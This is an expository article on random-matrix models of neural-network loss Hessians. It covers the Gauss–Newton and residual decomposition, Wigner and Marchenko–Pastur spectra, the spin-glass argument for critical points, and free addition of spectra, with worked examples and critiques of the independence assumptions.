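# Random-matrix models of neural-network Hessians and the independence assumptions behind them

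## What is a network's Hessian spectrum, and why model it with a random matrix?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training examples, with respect to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Hessian's eigenvalues, known together as its spectrum, describe how the loss curves around a given setting of the weights. For networks of practical size, the full matrix is far too large to compute exactly. Some theorists therefore replace it with a random matrix, whose entries are random variables, because mathematicians can calculate how the eigenvalues of certain large random matrices are distributed. The physicist Eugene Wigner introduced this method in the 1950s to study atomic nuclei. Pennington and Bahri (2017) applied it to the Hessian in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random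 Matrix Theory* by adding two classical random matrices together. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, chiefly that the entries are independent of one another, and there is no obvious reason to expect these assumptions to hold for a trained network.

### Curvature at a critical point

Take a network with P weights, collected in a vector w, and write L(w) for its loss. The gradient is the vector of the P first derivatives of L, and a critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. The Hessian H is a P × P matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. It is symmetric, since the order of differentiation makes no difference. For a small step δ away from a critical point,

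L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A step of length t from a critical point along a unit eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λt², so the loss rises if λ is positive, falls if λ is negative, and is flat to second order if λ is zero. If all P eigenvalues are positive, the critical point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, and training can still lower the loss from there. The index of a critical point is either the number of negative eigenvalues or that number divided by P, and random-matrix calculations nearly always give the fraction.

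A network with two weights is enough to show both cases. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. If we train it on one example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The gradient is (e·w₂, e·w₁), where e = w₁w₂ − 1 is the error, so the gradient is zero when the error is zero or when both weights are zero. The Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 2w₁w₂ − 1.

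At w = (0, 0), the loss is 0.5, and the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are −1. The eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so this point is a saddle, and its index, the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, is ½. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.490, while setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. At w = (1, 1), all four entries are 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the index is 0. This point is a minimum because the loss there is 0 and a squared loss cannot be negative. The eigenvalues alone would not show this, since one of them is zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), in which one weight grows as the other shrinks and their product barely changes.

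The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries and a million eigenvalues, too many to examine one by one. The spectral density summarizes them as a distribution in which each eigenvalue counts equally. Adams, Pennington and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices*, write it as an average of point masses, one at each eigenvalue. The index, expressed as a fraction, is the mass to the left of zero. For many random matrices, the spectral density approaches a fixed curve, called the limiting density, as the matrix grows without bound.

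The limiting density gives the fraction of eigenvalues in each range, not their number. If only ten eigenvalues are negative however large the matrix grows, the limiting density has no mass below zero, even though the critical point is a saddle.

### The Hessian splits into two parts

Suppose the network has n outputs and m training examples, which makes mn pairs of an example and an output. For pair k let ŷₖ be the network's output, yₖ the target and eₖ = ŷₖ − yₖ the error. The squared loss is

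L = (1/2m) Σₖ eₖ².

The targets do not depend on the weights, so one differentiation gives

∂L/∂wᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ eₖ · ∂ŷₖ/∂wᵢ,

and the product rule gives the second derivatives:

Hᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ (∂ŷₖ/∂wᵢ)(∂ŷₖ/∂wⱼ) + (1/m) Σₖ eₖ · ∂²ŷₖ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton term, H0. It contains only first derivatives of the outputs, and *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) describes it as keeping the curvature of the loss function and dropping the curvature of the model. The second sum is the residual term, H1, which weights the curvature of the model by the errors. In the two-weight network, H1 is zero on the diagonal and e elsewhere. Both eigenvalues come from H1 at the saddle, where H0 is zero, and from H0 at the minimum, where H1 is zero.

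H0 cannot have negative eigenvalues. It equals JJᵀ/m, where J is the P × mn matrix of first derivatives. For any direction v, the curvature vᵀH0v is therefore the squared length of Jᵀv divided by m, which is never negative. Any downward curvature in the loss must come from H1.

The same formula limits the rank of H0, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. J has mn columns, so the rank is at most mn, the number of examples times the number of outputs. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units, 100 outputs and no bias terms has 20,000 weights. If it is trained on 100 examples, there are 10,000 example–output pairs, so at least half the eigenvalues of H0 are zero. Theorists describe this with the parameter ratio φ, the number of weights divided by the number of example–output pairs, which is 2 here.

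More data loosens the bound but does not necessarily remove the zero eigenvalues. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived the exact rank of H0 for linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, the rank of H0 is q(r + K − q), where r is the rank of the input covariance matrix, K is the number of outputs and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. If the 100-unit network above is linear and its inputs vary in all 100 dimensions, the formula gives a rank of 10,000 out of a possible 20,000, however many examples there are. This is because the output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which has 10,000 entries, so half of the directions in weight space leave it unchanged to first order. Singh and colleagues found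 that their formulas for linear networks also track the numerical rank of the Hessian in networks with rectified and hyperbolic-tangent units. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, similarly argues that counting examples cannot explain the many near-zero eigenvalues of measured Hessians, since they persist when examples far outnumber weights.

H1 behaves differently because every term in it is multiplied by an error. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that, for least-squares problems, the gap between the Hessian and its Gauss–Newton part is at most the sum of the absolute errors times the largest curvature of any single residual. If that curvature stays bounded as the network comes to fit its examples exactly, H1 disappears and the Hessian equals H0. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the split has the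 same form, but the errors are p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the label, and H0 contains an extra factor, diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) shows that both terms therefore shrink as the predictions approach the labels, if the derivatives of the outputs stay bounded.

### Wigner and Wishart matrices

A Wigner matrix is an N × N symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. The usual convention gives each entry variance σ²/N. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all N² entries, which is about Nσ², so under this convention the average squared eigenvalue stays near σ² at every size. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning*, give the limiting density, the semicircle law:

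ρ(x) = √(4σ² − x²) / (2πσ²) for x between −2σ and 2σ, and zero outside.

The curve does not depend on the distribution of the individual entries beyond their variance. Coin flips scaled to the right variance give the same curve as normal variables, a fact that *Universality of Wigner random matrices* (2010) treats as the starting point of its subject. This insensitivity to the details of the entries is called universality.

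The Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE) is the version with normally distributed entries. Its diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others, which does not change the limiting density. The probability of a GOE matrix depends only on the sum of its squared entries, and rotating the coordinate axes does not change that sum. Weidenmüller and Mitchell (2008), in *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Physics*, explain that the eigenvectors therefore have no preferred direction and are statistically independent of the eigenvalues.

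Wishart matrices are older. *From random matrices to systems of particles in interaction* (2025) traces them to John Wishart's statistical work of 1928 and dates the formula for their limiting density, due to Marchenko and Pastur, to the end of the 1960s. Let X have N rows and n columns of independent entries with mean zero and variance 1, and form XXᵀ/n. If N and n grow together with the ratio c = N/n fixed, the density tends to the Marchenko–Pastur law:

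ρ(x) = √((x − a)(b − x)) / (2πcx) for x between a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)².

When c exceeds 1, the distribution also has a point mass of 1 − 1/c at zero, because a matrix built from n columns has rank at most n. At c = ¼, all the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. At c = 1, they lie between 0 and 4. At c = 4, three quarters of them are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

Wishart and Wigner matrices appeal to network theorists because they resemble the two parts of the Hessian. H0 has the form JJᵀ, so it would be a Wishart matrix if the entries of J were independent, with the parameter ratio φ in place of c. H1 is symmetric and can have eigenvalues of either sign, so a Wigner matrix is the natural model for it. But the entries of J are not independent, and this changes the spectrum. For the 100-unit linear network with 400 examples, φ is ½ and the Marchenko–Pastur law has no mass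 at zero, whereas the rank formula of Singh and colleagues puts half the eigenvalues there.

In a linear network, the residual term H1 has blocks of zeros, unlike a Wigner matrix. The output is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed, so the blocks that pair a layer with itself are zero, as the diagonal was in the two-weight example.

### Wigner's reasoning about nuclei

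Theorists invoke a precedent from experiments on slow neutrons. Neutrons striking a heavy nucleus produce sharp resonances, each marking an energy level of the nucleus that absorbs them. For thorium-232 the resonances lie about 20 electronvolts apart. Weidenmüller and Mitchell compare this with the typical spacing of several hundred thousand electronvolts in a model where every particle in the nucleus moves independently. Niels Bohr concluded in 1936 that the particles must interact strongly. In quantum mechanics the energy levels are the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Hamiltonian, and in the 1950s nobody knew the Hamiltonian of a heavy nucleus.

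Wigner kept the one thing physicists knew about the nuclear Hamiltonian, its symmetry. The laws governing a nucleus are the same with time reversed, so the Hamiltonian can be written as a real symmetric matrix. He then studied the whole collection of matrices with that symmetry instead of the one that belongs to the actual nucleus, which Papenbrock and Weidenmüller call "the decisive and unusual step" in *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Spectra*. The probability of a matrix must not change under rotation, so that no direction is favoured. It is then possible to make statements about almost every matrix in the collection that could not be made about one unknown Hamiltonian. A related property, ergodicity, justifies comparing the collection with a single nucleus, because for almost every matrix an average along its own spectrum agrees with the average over the collection.

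Porter and Rosenzweig showed that if a random matrix is rotation invariant and its entries are independent, the entries must be normal. Freeman Dyson, who put the theory on a firmer mathematical footing, thought the invariance natural but called the independence "artificial and without clear physical motivation" in *Statistical Theory of the Energy Levels of Complex Systems. I* (1962). He also judged the semicircle "totally unlike the level distribution of a nucleus". The semicircle's failure did not matter to physicists, because they took the average spacing between levels from the data and used the theory only to predict how individual spacings fluctuate around that average. Papenbrock and Weidenmüller describe the agreement with 1,726 measured spacings as impressive.

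The GOE's record with nuclei offers less support for using it on networks than it first appears, because a theorist who wants the index of a critical point needs the overall shape of the spectrum, which the GOE gets wrong for nuclei. The reason for using randomness also differs. The Hessian of a given network can be written as a formula in its weights and data, but its eigenvalues are hard to obtain, and treating the matrix as random makes the mathematics tractable. The GOE also assumes that the matrix has no preferred directions, and it is unclear why this should hold for a Hessian, whose coordinates are weights in particular layers. Singh and colleagues object that most approaches of this type do not account for layers.

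Dyson wrote that a nucleus departing from the average would be no disaster, because the departure would reveal structure that the hypothesis of total ignorance had left out. A random matrix can similarly serve as a baseline that makes structure in the Hessian visible, which is a more modest use than predicting the spectrum.

### What a theorist of networks hopes to learn

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss downhill, so a local minimum with a high loss could trap it. Whether such minima exist depends on the index of the high-loss critical points. If the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue at every critical point above some level of loss, then all the minima lie below that level, and a network that reaches any of them has a reasonably low loss.

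The two parts of the Hessian suggest a possible explanation. When the loss is high, the errors are large, so H1 is large and its negative eigenvalues can outweigh the upward curvature of H0. As the loss falls, H1 shrinks, H0 dominates and the Hessian's negative eigenvalues disappear. Pennington and Bahri aim to turn this explanation into a formula for the index as a function of the energy ε (the loss at the critical point divided by the number of outputs) and the parameter ratio φ. To do this, they need the spectrum of H0 + H1, which the separate spectra of H0 and H1 do not in general determine. They therefore assume that the two matrices are freely independent, which roughly means that their eigenvectors lie at generic angles to one another.

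A Wigner matrix alone cannot explain how the index of a critical point depends on the loss. Its semicircle spectrum is symmetric about zero, so half of its mass is negative and every critical point would be a saddle with an index of ½ at any loss. Another term has to shift the spectrum upward as the loss falls, and in Pennington and Bahri's model the Wishart part does this.

### Three sources of randomness

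The word "random" covers three different things in this literature, and theorems about one do not carry over to the others.

Before training, software draws the weights independently at random, so the Hessian at initialization is a random matrix. Singh and colleagues note that their condition on the ranks of the weight matrices holds there with high probability. The weights can't be assumed independent at critical points, because training has by then fitted them to the data and to one another. Ge and colleagues suggest that training may add only a low-rank perturbation to the random starting point. If so, part of the argument for a random-matrix model would still hold after training.

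The data can be random if we treat the training examples as independent draws from a population. For fixed weights, each example then contributes an independent matrix to the Hessian, and the average over m examples fluctuates around the Hessian of the expected loss. But the weights at a critical point of the training loss depend on those same examples, so the matrices are generally not independent there.

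The Hessian can also be random by assumption. The theorist chooses a family of random matrices and assumes that the Hessian is a typical member, so weights and data enter only through a few summary numbers such as ε and φ. Pennington and Bahri use all three sources of randomness. Tanner, in *Random DNN training landscape*, lists their assumptions as independent normal weights, independent random data, normally distributed errors and free independence. They then model H0 as a Wishart matrix and H1 as a Wigner matrix. Arjevani objects that such accounts, even those that derive the family of matrices from a probabilistic model, do not explain what determines the spectrum at any particular critical point.

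The Hessian of the 100-unit linear network has 200,010,000 distinct entries, each a polynomial in the network's 20,000 weights and, with 100 examples, 20,000 input and target values. No polynomial map can turn 40,000 random numbers into two hundred million independent normal ones, so the entries of this Hessian cannot be independent, whatever the distribution of the weights and data. The model can still be right about the spectrum, which is all it is meant to predict, and universality gives some reason to hope so. But the universality behind the semicircle law removes only the assumption that the entries are normally distributed, and still requires them to be independent.

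## How does the spin-glass argument turn the Hessian into a Gaussian random matrix?

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), published two years before Pennington and Bahri's work, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues derived a random-matrix Hessian from the formula for a network's output. Instead of assuming a random Hessian at the outset, they made assumptions about the inputs, units and weights that gave the loss the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a model physicists use for magnets whose atomic spins point in irregular directions. Mathematicians had already shown that, at a critical point of known energy, the Hessian of that energy is a GOE matrix plus a multiple of the identity.

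### Random landscapes before 2015

The idea that critical points with a high loss are saddles came from physics. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. They calculated the average number of critical points at each energy and index. The Hessian's spectrum at a critical point is a semicircle, and its centre moves up as the energy falls. Below a critical energy ε_c the typical semicircle lies wholly above zero, so nearly all critical points are minima. Just above ε_c the index, as a fraction, is

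α ≈ (4√2/3π) · |(ε − ε_c)/ε_c|^(3/2).

The power 3/2 comes from the edge of the semicircle, where the density rises as a square root.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, looked for the same pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). On MNIST they ran 200 searches with Newton's method, which can converge to a critical point of any index. Half started near weights visited during training, and half started from random weights. The index rose with the error along a narrow curve, as Bray and Dean's theory predicts. The spectra shifted left as the error grew, but they were not semicircles and had a large peak at zero. It is also hard to know which critical points such a search misses. Bray and Dean had raised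 a similar worry that the choice of starting configurations may bias the sample in simulated glasses.

Choromanska and colleagues remark that this evidence did not explain theoretically why a network should resemble a Gaussian field, and their derivation was meant to provide that explanation.

### The output as a sum over paths

Take a network with rectified units, one output, no bias terms and p layers of weights. (Choromanska and colleagues call this number H, hence "H-spin"; the physicists' letter p avoids confusion with the Hessian.) A rectified unit passes on its weighted input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For a given input, then, each unit is either on or off, and each input value reaches the output along the paths whose units are all on. A path uses one weight from each layer, so the output is

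Y = q Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ wᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ … wᵢⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾.

Here i runs over the inputs and j over the paths that start at input i. Xᵢⱼ is the input value that the path carries, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, and q is a scaling constant. The formula is exact. All paths from one input carry the same value, so Xᵢ₁ = Xᵢ₂ = Xᵢ₃ = ….

A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output has 2,525 weights and 2,500 paths, 25 from each input.

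### What the derivation assumes

Choromanska and colleagues treat the Xᵢⱼ as independent standard normal variables. In the example, this gives 2,500 independent numbers, although the real network has only 100 inputs. No data can satisfy this assumption, because the 25 paths from each pixel all carry the same number. The problem gets worse with depth, since with two hidden layers of 100 units, each input feeds 10,000 paths. The 2015 paper acknowledges the dependence and calls its subject a "fully decoupled model". Real pixels are also neither normally distributed nor independent of their neighbours, but this matters less because one could generate data that were both.

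Each path activity Aᵢⱼ is modeled as a coin flip that is independent of the inputs and comes up 1 with the same probability ρ. Averaging over the flips then replaces every Aᵢⱼ with ρ. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which units are on, and paths that share a unit depend on each other. In the example, when a hidden unit switches off, all 100 paths through it become inactive. Averaging also removes the nonlinearity from the model, because once every Aᵢⱼ is a constant, the sum over paths is ρ times the output of a linear network.

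Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the derivation from rectified units to general activation functions and found the same number of critical points to leading exponential order. They count this in the theory's favour, since a result limited to rectified units would be worrying, but also against it, because the choice of activation function can greatly affect training.

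The next assumption is that the network's weights are redundant. The 2015 paper cites evidence that up to 95% of a large network's weights can be predicted from the rest with almost no loss of accuracy, and it assumes that a network with few distinct weight values, shared among many connections, can replace the original. If the two networks classify a fraction ε of inputs differently, the correlation between the signs of their outputs is at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.96 when ε is 1%. To check this assumption, Choromanska and colleagues trained a network on part of MNIST with only three permitted weight values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. But two networks can agree on nearly every label and still have very different second derivatives, and sharing weights also changes the size of the Hessian.

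Uniformity means that the distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of p of them occurs about equally often. Choromanska and colleagues then set the number of distinct weights to Λ, the p-th root of the number of paths, so that each ordered product occurs exactly once. In the example Λ is √2500 = 50, so a function of 50 variables replaces a network of 2,525 weights. The products include squares such as w₁w₁, which cannot occur in a network whose layers have separate weights, so this step removes the layer structure. The spin glass therefore lacks the zero blocks that the residual term H1 has in a linear network, where a layer pairs with itself.

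The weights must also lie on a sphere, meaning that their squares add up to a constant, which rescaling turns into Λ. Ordinary training imposes no such condition, although a penalty on large weights also limits their size. The model needs the constraint because doubling all the weights multiplies the path sum by 2ᵖ, so without it the energy would have no lowest value.

Finally, the loss has to be linear in the output. For the absolute loss |Yₜ − Y|, Choromanska and colleagues set the label Yₜ to plus or minus the largest output that any weights can produce. The error then never changes sign, so the absolute value can be removed. The hinge loss is zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin. They model whether it is zero as another independent coin flip, although the output actually determines this.

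A linear loss has no curvature, so the Gauss–Newton term H0 vanishes and the spin glass models only H1. The label also drops out because the inputs are symmetric about zero, so changing the sign of the output doesn't change its distribution. The model therefore contains no relation between inputs and labels for a network to learn.

### The loss as a spin-glass energy

After these steps, and without additive and multiplicative constants, the loss is

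L(w) = Λ^(−(p−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…iₚ} w_{i₁} … w_{iₚ}, with w₁² + … + w_Λ² = Λ,

where each index runs from 1 to Λ. This is the Hamiltonian, or energy function, of the p-spin spherical spin glass. The weights play the part of the spins, and the Xs are random couplings, each tying together p spins.

The formula describes the loss on one random input. If we average m such losses with independent couplings, the average has the same distribution as a single loss divided by √m. More data would therefore flatten this landscape towards zero without otherwise changing its distribution. The loss of a real network instead approaches the expected loss over the population, which still varies with the weights because inputs and labels are related.

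### Why the Hessian is a shifted GOE matrix

At a fixed w, the energy L(w) is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal. For the same reason, its values at several points and its derivatives, including the entries of the Hessian, are jointly normal. The covariance between L(w) and L(w′) is ΛRᵖ, where R is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Because the covariance depends only on this angle, no direction on the sphere is special. This invariance follows from the independence of the couplings in the spin glass, whereas Wigner had to assume it.

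Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, obtained the joint distribution of the energy, gradient and Hessian by differentiating the covariance. The gradient turns out to be independent of the other two, so setting it to zero does not alter them. The energy is correlated only with the diagonal entries of the Hessian. At an energy of Λu, for large Λ, the Hessian has the distribution of

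G − puI,

where G is a GOE matrix with σ² = p(p − 1) and I is the identity matrix.

The shift −pu comes from the spherical constraint. A path along the sphere bends towards the centre, so the second derivative of L along the path includes a term from the slope of L in the radial direction. Every term of L has degree p, so this slope is proportional to p times the energy. When the energy is negative, all the eigenvalues move up by the same amount. The constraint thus raises the eigenvalues, as the Wishart part does in Pennington and Bahri's model. Real networks are not trained on a sphere, so the shift in their spectra probably has a different origin.

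The semicircle is centred at −pu and extends 2√(p(p − 1)) to each side. It clears zero when u falls below −E∞, where

E∞ = 2√((p − 1)/p).

For p = 3, E∞ is about 1.633. The fraction of negative eigenvalues is ½ at u = 0, about 0.14 at u = −1, about 0.014 at u = −1.5, and zero for u ≤ −1.633.

### Counting the critical points

These fractions describe the Hessian at a given energy, but not how many critical points there are. Auffinger and colleagues use the Kac–Rice formula to count them. In one dimension, the expected number of zeros of a random function g is the integral over x of the probability density of g(x) at 0, multiplied by the average of |g′(x)| given that g(x) = 0. The slope factor corrects for steep crossings, where g is close to zero over only a short range of x. For critical points, the gradient replaces g, and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |g′(x)|.

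Expected absolute determinants are usually hard to calculate, but the GOE allows a shortcut. The absolute determinant of M − xI is the product of the distances |λᵢ − x| from x to each eigenvalue of M. The joint density of GOE eigenvalues has a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair of eigenvalues, so multiplying the density by this determinant adds the same distance factors as including one more eigenvalue at x. This turns the expected number of critical points with k negative eigenvalues into an average over the (k+1)-th smallest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix with one more row and column. The step relies on the exact eigenvalue density of the GOE, which other Wigner matrices do not share.

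For large Λ, the expected number of critical points with k negative eigenvalues and energy below Λu grows as exp(ΛΘₖ(u)). For u at or below −E∞,

Θₖ(u) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)u²/(4(p − 1)) − (k + 1)·I₁(u).

I₁(u) measures how unlikely it is that the smallest GOE eigenvalue lies that far outside the semicircle. Each additional negative eigenvalue lowers Θₖ(u) by another I₁(u), so saddles below −E∞ are exponentially rarer than minima. Let −Eₖ be the value of u at which Θₖ reaches zero. Below −Eₖ, the expected number of critical points with k negative eigenvalues tends to zero, and so does the probability that one exists. The values E₀, E₁, E₂, … decrease towards E∞, which produces the layers. For p = 3, the formulas give the following layers.

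| Energy per variable, u | Critical points, with probability tending to 1 |
|---|---|
| below −1.657 | none |
| −1.657 to −1.653 | minima only |
| −1.653 to −1.650 | minima, and saddles with one negative eigenvalue |
| −1.650 up to −1.633 | saddles with two, then three, then more negative eigenvalues also appear |
| above −1.633 | only saddles whose number of negative eigenvalues grows without bound as Λ grows |

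All the minima lie in the band between −E₀ and −E∞. At p = 3, even the worst of them is within 1.5% of the depth of the global minimum. With Λ = 1,000, there are on the order of 10¹⁵⁰ critical points but only about 10⁶ minima, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. But the band is wider for deeper networks. At p = 10, by the same formulas, it runs from −2.135 to −1.897, so a minimum can be up to 11% shallower than the global one. The claim that all minima are nearly as good as the best one is therefore weaker for deeper networks, even if we grant every assumption.

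As Auffinger and colleagues acknowledged, the expected number of critical points can rule them out but can't show that they exist, because a few exceptional draws of the couplings could account for the whole average. The usual remedy is to calculate the second moment by counting pairs of critical points. According to *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026), this is a harder problem involving two correlated matrices of modified GOE type. *The complexity of spherical p-spin models* (2015) used this approach, and *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure p-spin models at arbitrary energies* (2021) extended the concentration results to other energies. The mathematics of the spin glass is therefore sound, but the step from the network to the spin glass is doubtful. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, argues that even a few outliers in the Hessian would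 destroy the layered structure.

Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent gets past the high saddles, which have many downward directions, and stops in the band. Reaching the global minimum from there would require crossing barriers whose height grows in proportion to Λ, which takes exponentially long. They thought this mattered little, because the global minimum of the training loss often overfits.

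### The experiments of 2015

To test the analogy, Choromanska and colleagues ran gradient descent on simulated spin glasses with Λ between 25 and 500, from 1,000 starting points for each value of Λ. They also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units. They trained each network for 200 passes through MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels.

In both systems, the final losses varied less as the size grew. Small spin glasses often ended in poor minima, while large ones ended close to −E∞. The networks' training losses ranged from roughly 0.115 to 0.135 with 25 hidden units and from roughly 0.065 to 0.069 with 250. The main comparison used test losses, rescaled by a fitted curve, although the theory concerns the training loss. The correlation between training and test loss across networks fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.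 Choromanska and colleagues took this as further evidence that searching for the lowest training loss is of limited use.

They also computed Hessian eigenvalues for networks with 10 to 100 hidden units, counting any eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in size as zero. Every solution was a minimum or a low-index saddle, with at most around 1% of its eigenvalues negative. A network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units has at least 2,500 weights, so 1% is 25 or more downward directions, and the match with the theory's prediction for the band is looser than the percentage suggests. The cut-off could also hide many small negative eigenvalues.

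A more basic difficulty is that a network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so its counterpart is the 2-spin glass, which Auffinger and colleagues treat as a trivial case. Its energy is a quadratic form, and its 2Λ critical points are the eigenvectors of a single GOE matrix, each taken with both signs. The only minima are the two global ones, so the band has no width. The theoretical curves in the 2015 paper are for p = 3. For the networks trained in that paper, the theory predicts that all runs on the same data reach the same loss at every network size, not a spread that shrinks as the network grows. The bunching is a real and useful observation, but it is poor evidence for the spin-glass explanation.

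### The objection from training dynamics

In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, including Ben Arous and LeCun from the 2015 paper, compared how neural networks and spin glasses change over time. They trained four kinds of network on MNIST and the CIFAR image sets. These included a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million, and an even larger network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units. They compared these networks with a 3-spin glass after a sudden cooling. In each system they tracked the loss or energy and measured how far the weights or spins moved between two times. The longer a glass has been running, the longer it takes to move a given distance.

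The networks also aged while their loss was falling. In both systems, the slowdown seems to come from a growing number of nearly flat directions rather than from barriers. The spin glass, however, gets stuck at its highest and widest minima, near −E∞, and would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom. The networks' training loss fell almost to zero, its lowest possible value. The ageing then stopped and the weights kept moving around at the bottom, although the residual network was not trained long enough to show this clearly. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that the two landscapes differ qualitatively.

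The spin-glass theorems count critical points and do not cover where training ends up, so networks that reach zero training loss do not contradict them. Such networks do count against the 2015 paper's conjecture, which is about where gradient descent stops. The practical conclusion still holds, since these networks do better than the theory predicted, but the theory no longer explains why they do well.

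A better reply is that the 2015 model describes networks that are too small for their data, and the mistake is to extend it to large ones. Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer of their simplest network to 10 units, too few to fit the data. Its loss levelled off above zero, and its weights moved much like the spins of a glass. The spin glass resembles such a network by construction, because it has Λᵖ independent couplings and only Λ variables to satisfy them.

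Later evidence makes even this less certain. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained about 10,000 networks with gradient descent plus random noise, whose strength acts as a temperature. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and some were too small to fit their data while others were large enough. At low temperatures they saw ageing. They did not see caging, in which a glass rattles around one configuration for a long time before it escapes, in either the smaller or the larger networks. They also did not find that relaxation times diverge at a temperature above zero, as they do in a glass.

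## What does it mean to add two spectra freely?

A model that keeps the Gauss–Newton term H0, unlike the spin-glass model, needs the spectrum of the sum H0 + H1. That spectrum depends on the eigenvalues of each part and on how the eigenvectors of the two parts are oriented relative to each other. Free probability, which Dan Voiculescu created in the 1980s to study algebras of operators, gives a rule for computing the spectrum of the sum for one arrangement of the eigenvectors, roughly the one we would expect by chance in a very large space.

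### Two spectra with many possible sums

Let A and B be symmetric N × N matrices, each with half its eigenvalues at +1 and half at −1. If they have the same eigenvectors, with the same eigenvalue for each, then B = A, and A + B has half its eigenvalues at +2 and half at −2. If the eigenvectors stay the same but B's eigenvalues are shuffled among them at random, the eigenvalues still add in pairs. For large N, about a quarter of the eigenvalues of A + B are then −2, half are 0 and a quarter are +2.

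In general the two matrices have different eigenvectors. The simplest case is two-dimensional. Let A be diagonal with entries 1 and −1, and let B be the same matrix with its axes turned through an angle θ. The eigenvalues of A + B are then ±2|cos θ|, which can be anything from −2 to 2. If θ is uniformly random, they follow the arcsine density:

ρ(x) = 1/(π√(4 − x²)) for x between −2 and 2.

*Partial freeness of random matrices* (Chen, Van Voorhis and Edelman, 2012) uses this pair as its opening example. When A and B are large and their eigenvectors are in generic position, a single sum A + B has the arcsine density without averaging over θ. This is because a change of axes splits A and B into 2 × 2 blocks of this kind, each with its own angle, and the angles spread out evenly. A third of the sum's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and another third lie within 0.27 of either end.

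| Eigenvectors of A and B | Eigenvalues of A + B | Average square | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| same, with the same signs | ±2 | 4 | 16 |
| same, with independent signs | −2, 0, 2 (weights ¼, ½, ¼) | 2 | 8 |
| in generic position | arcsine density on [−2, 2] | 2 | 6 |

### What free independence requires

The normalised trace of an N × N matrix M, written tr(M), is the sum of its diagonal entries divided by N, which equals its average eigenvalue. The average k-th power of the eigenvalues is tr(Mᵏ), called the k-th moment. The moments together determine the spectral density if the eigenvalues stay within a bounded range.

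To get the fourth moment of A + B, we expand (A + B)⁴ into 16 products. Their order matters, because A and B generally do not commute, so ABAB and AABB can have different traces. The spectra of A and B do not determine tr(ABAB), and free independence is a rule that supplies this trace and all the others like it. A and B are free if

tr[p₁(A) q₁(B) p₂(A) q₂(B) … pₖ(A) qₖ(B)] = 0

for every k and all polynomials pᵢ and qᵢ for which each tr pᵢ(A) and each tr qᵢ(B) is zero. For random matrices, tr also includes an average over the draws. To calculate a mixed trace, we subtract from each factor its own trace, set the alternating product to zero, and expand. With two factors this gives tr(AB) = tr(A)tr(B). With four it gives

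tr(ABAB) = tr(A²)tr(B)² + tr(A)²tr(B²) − tr(A)²tr(B)².

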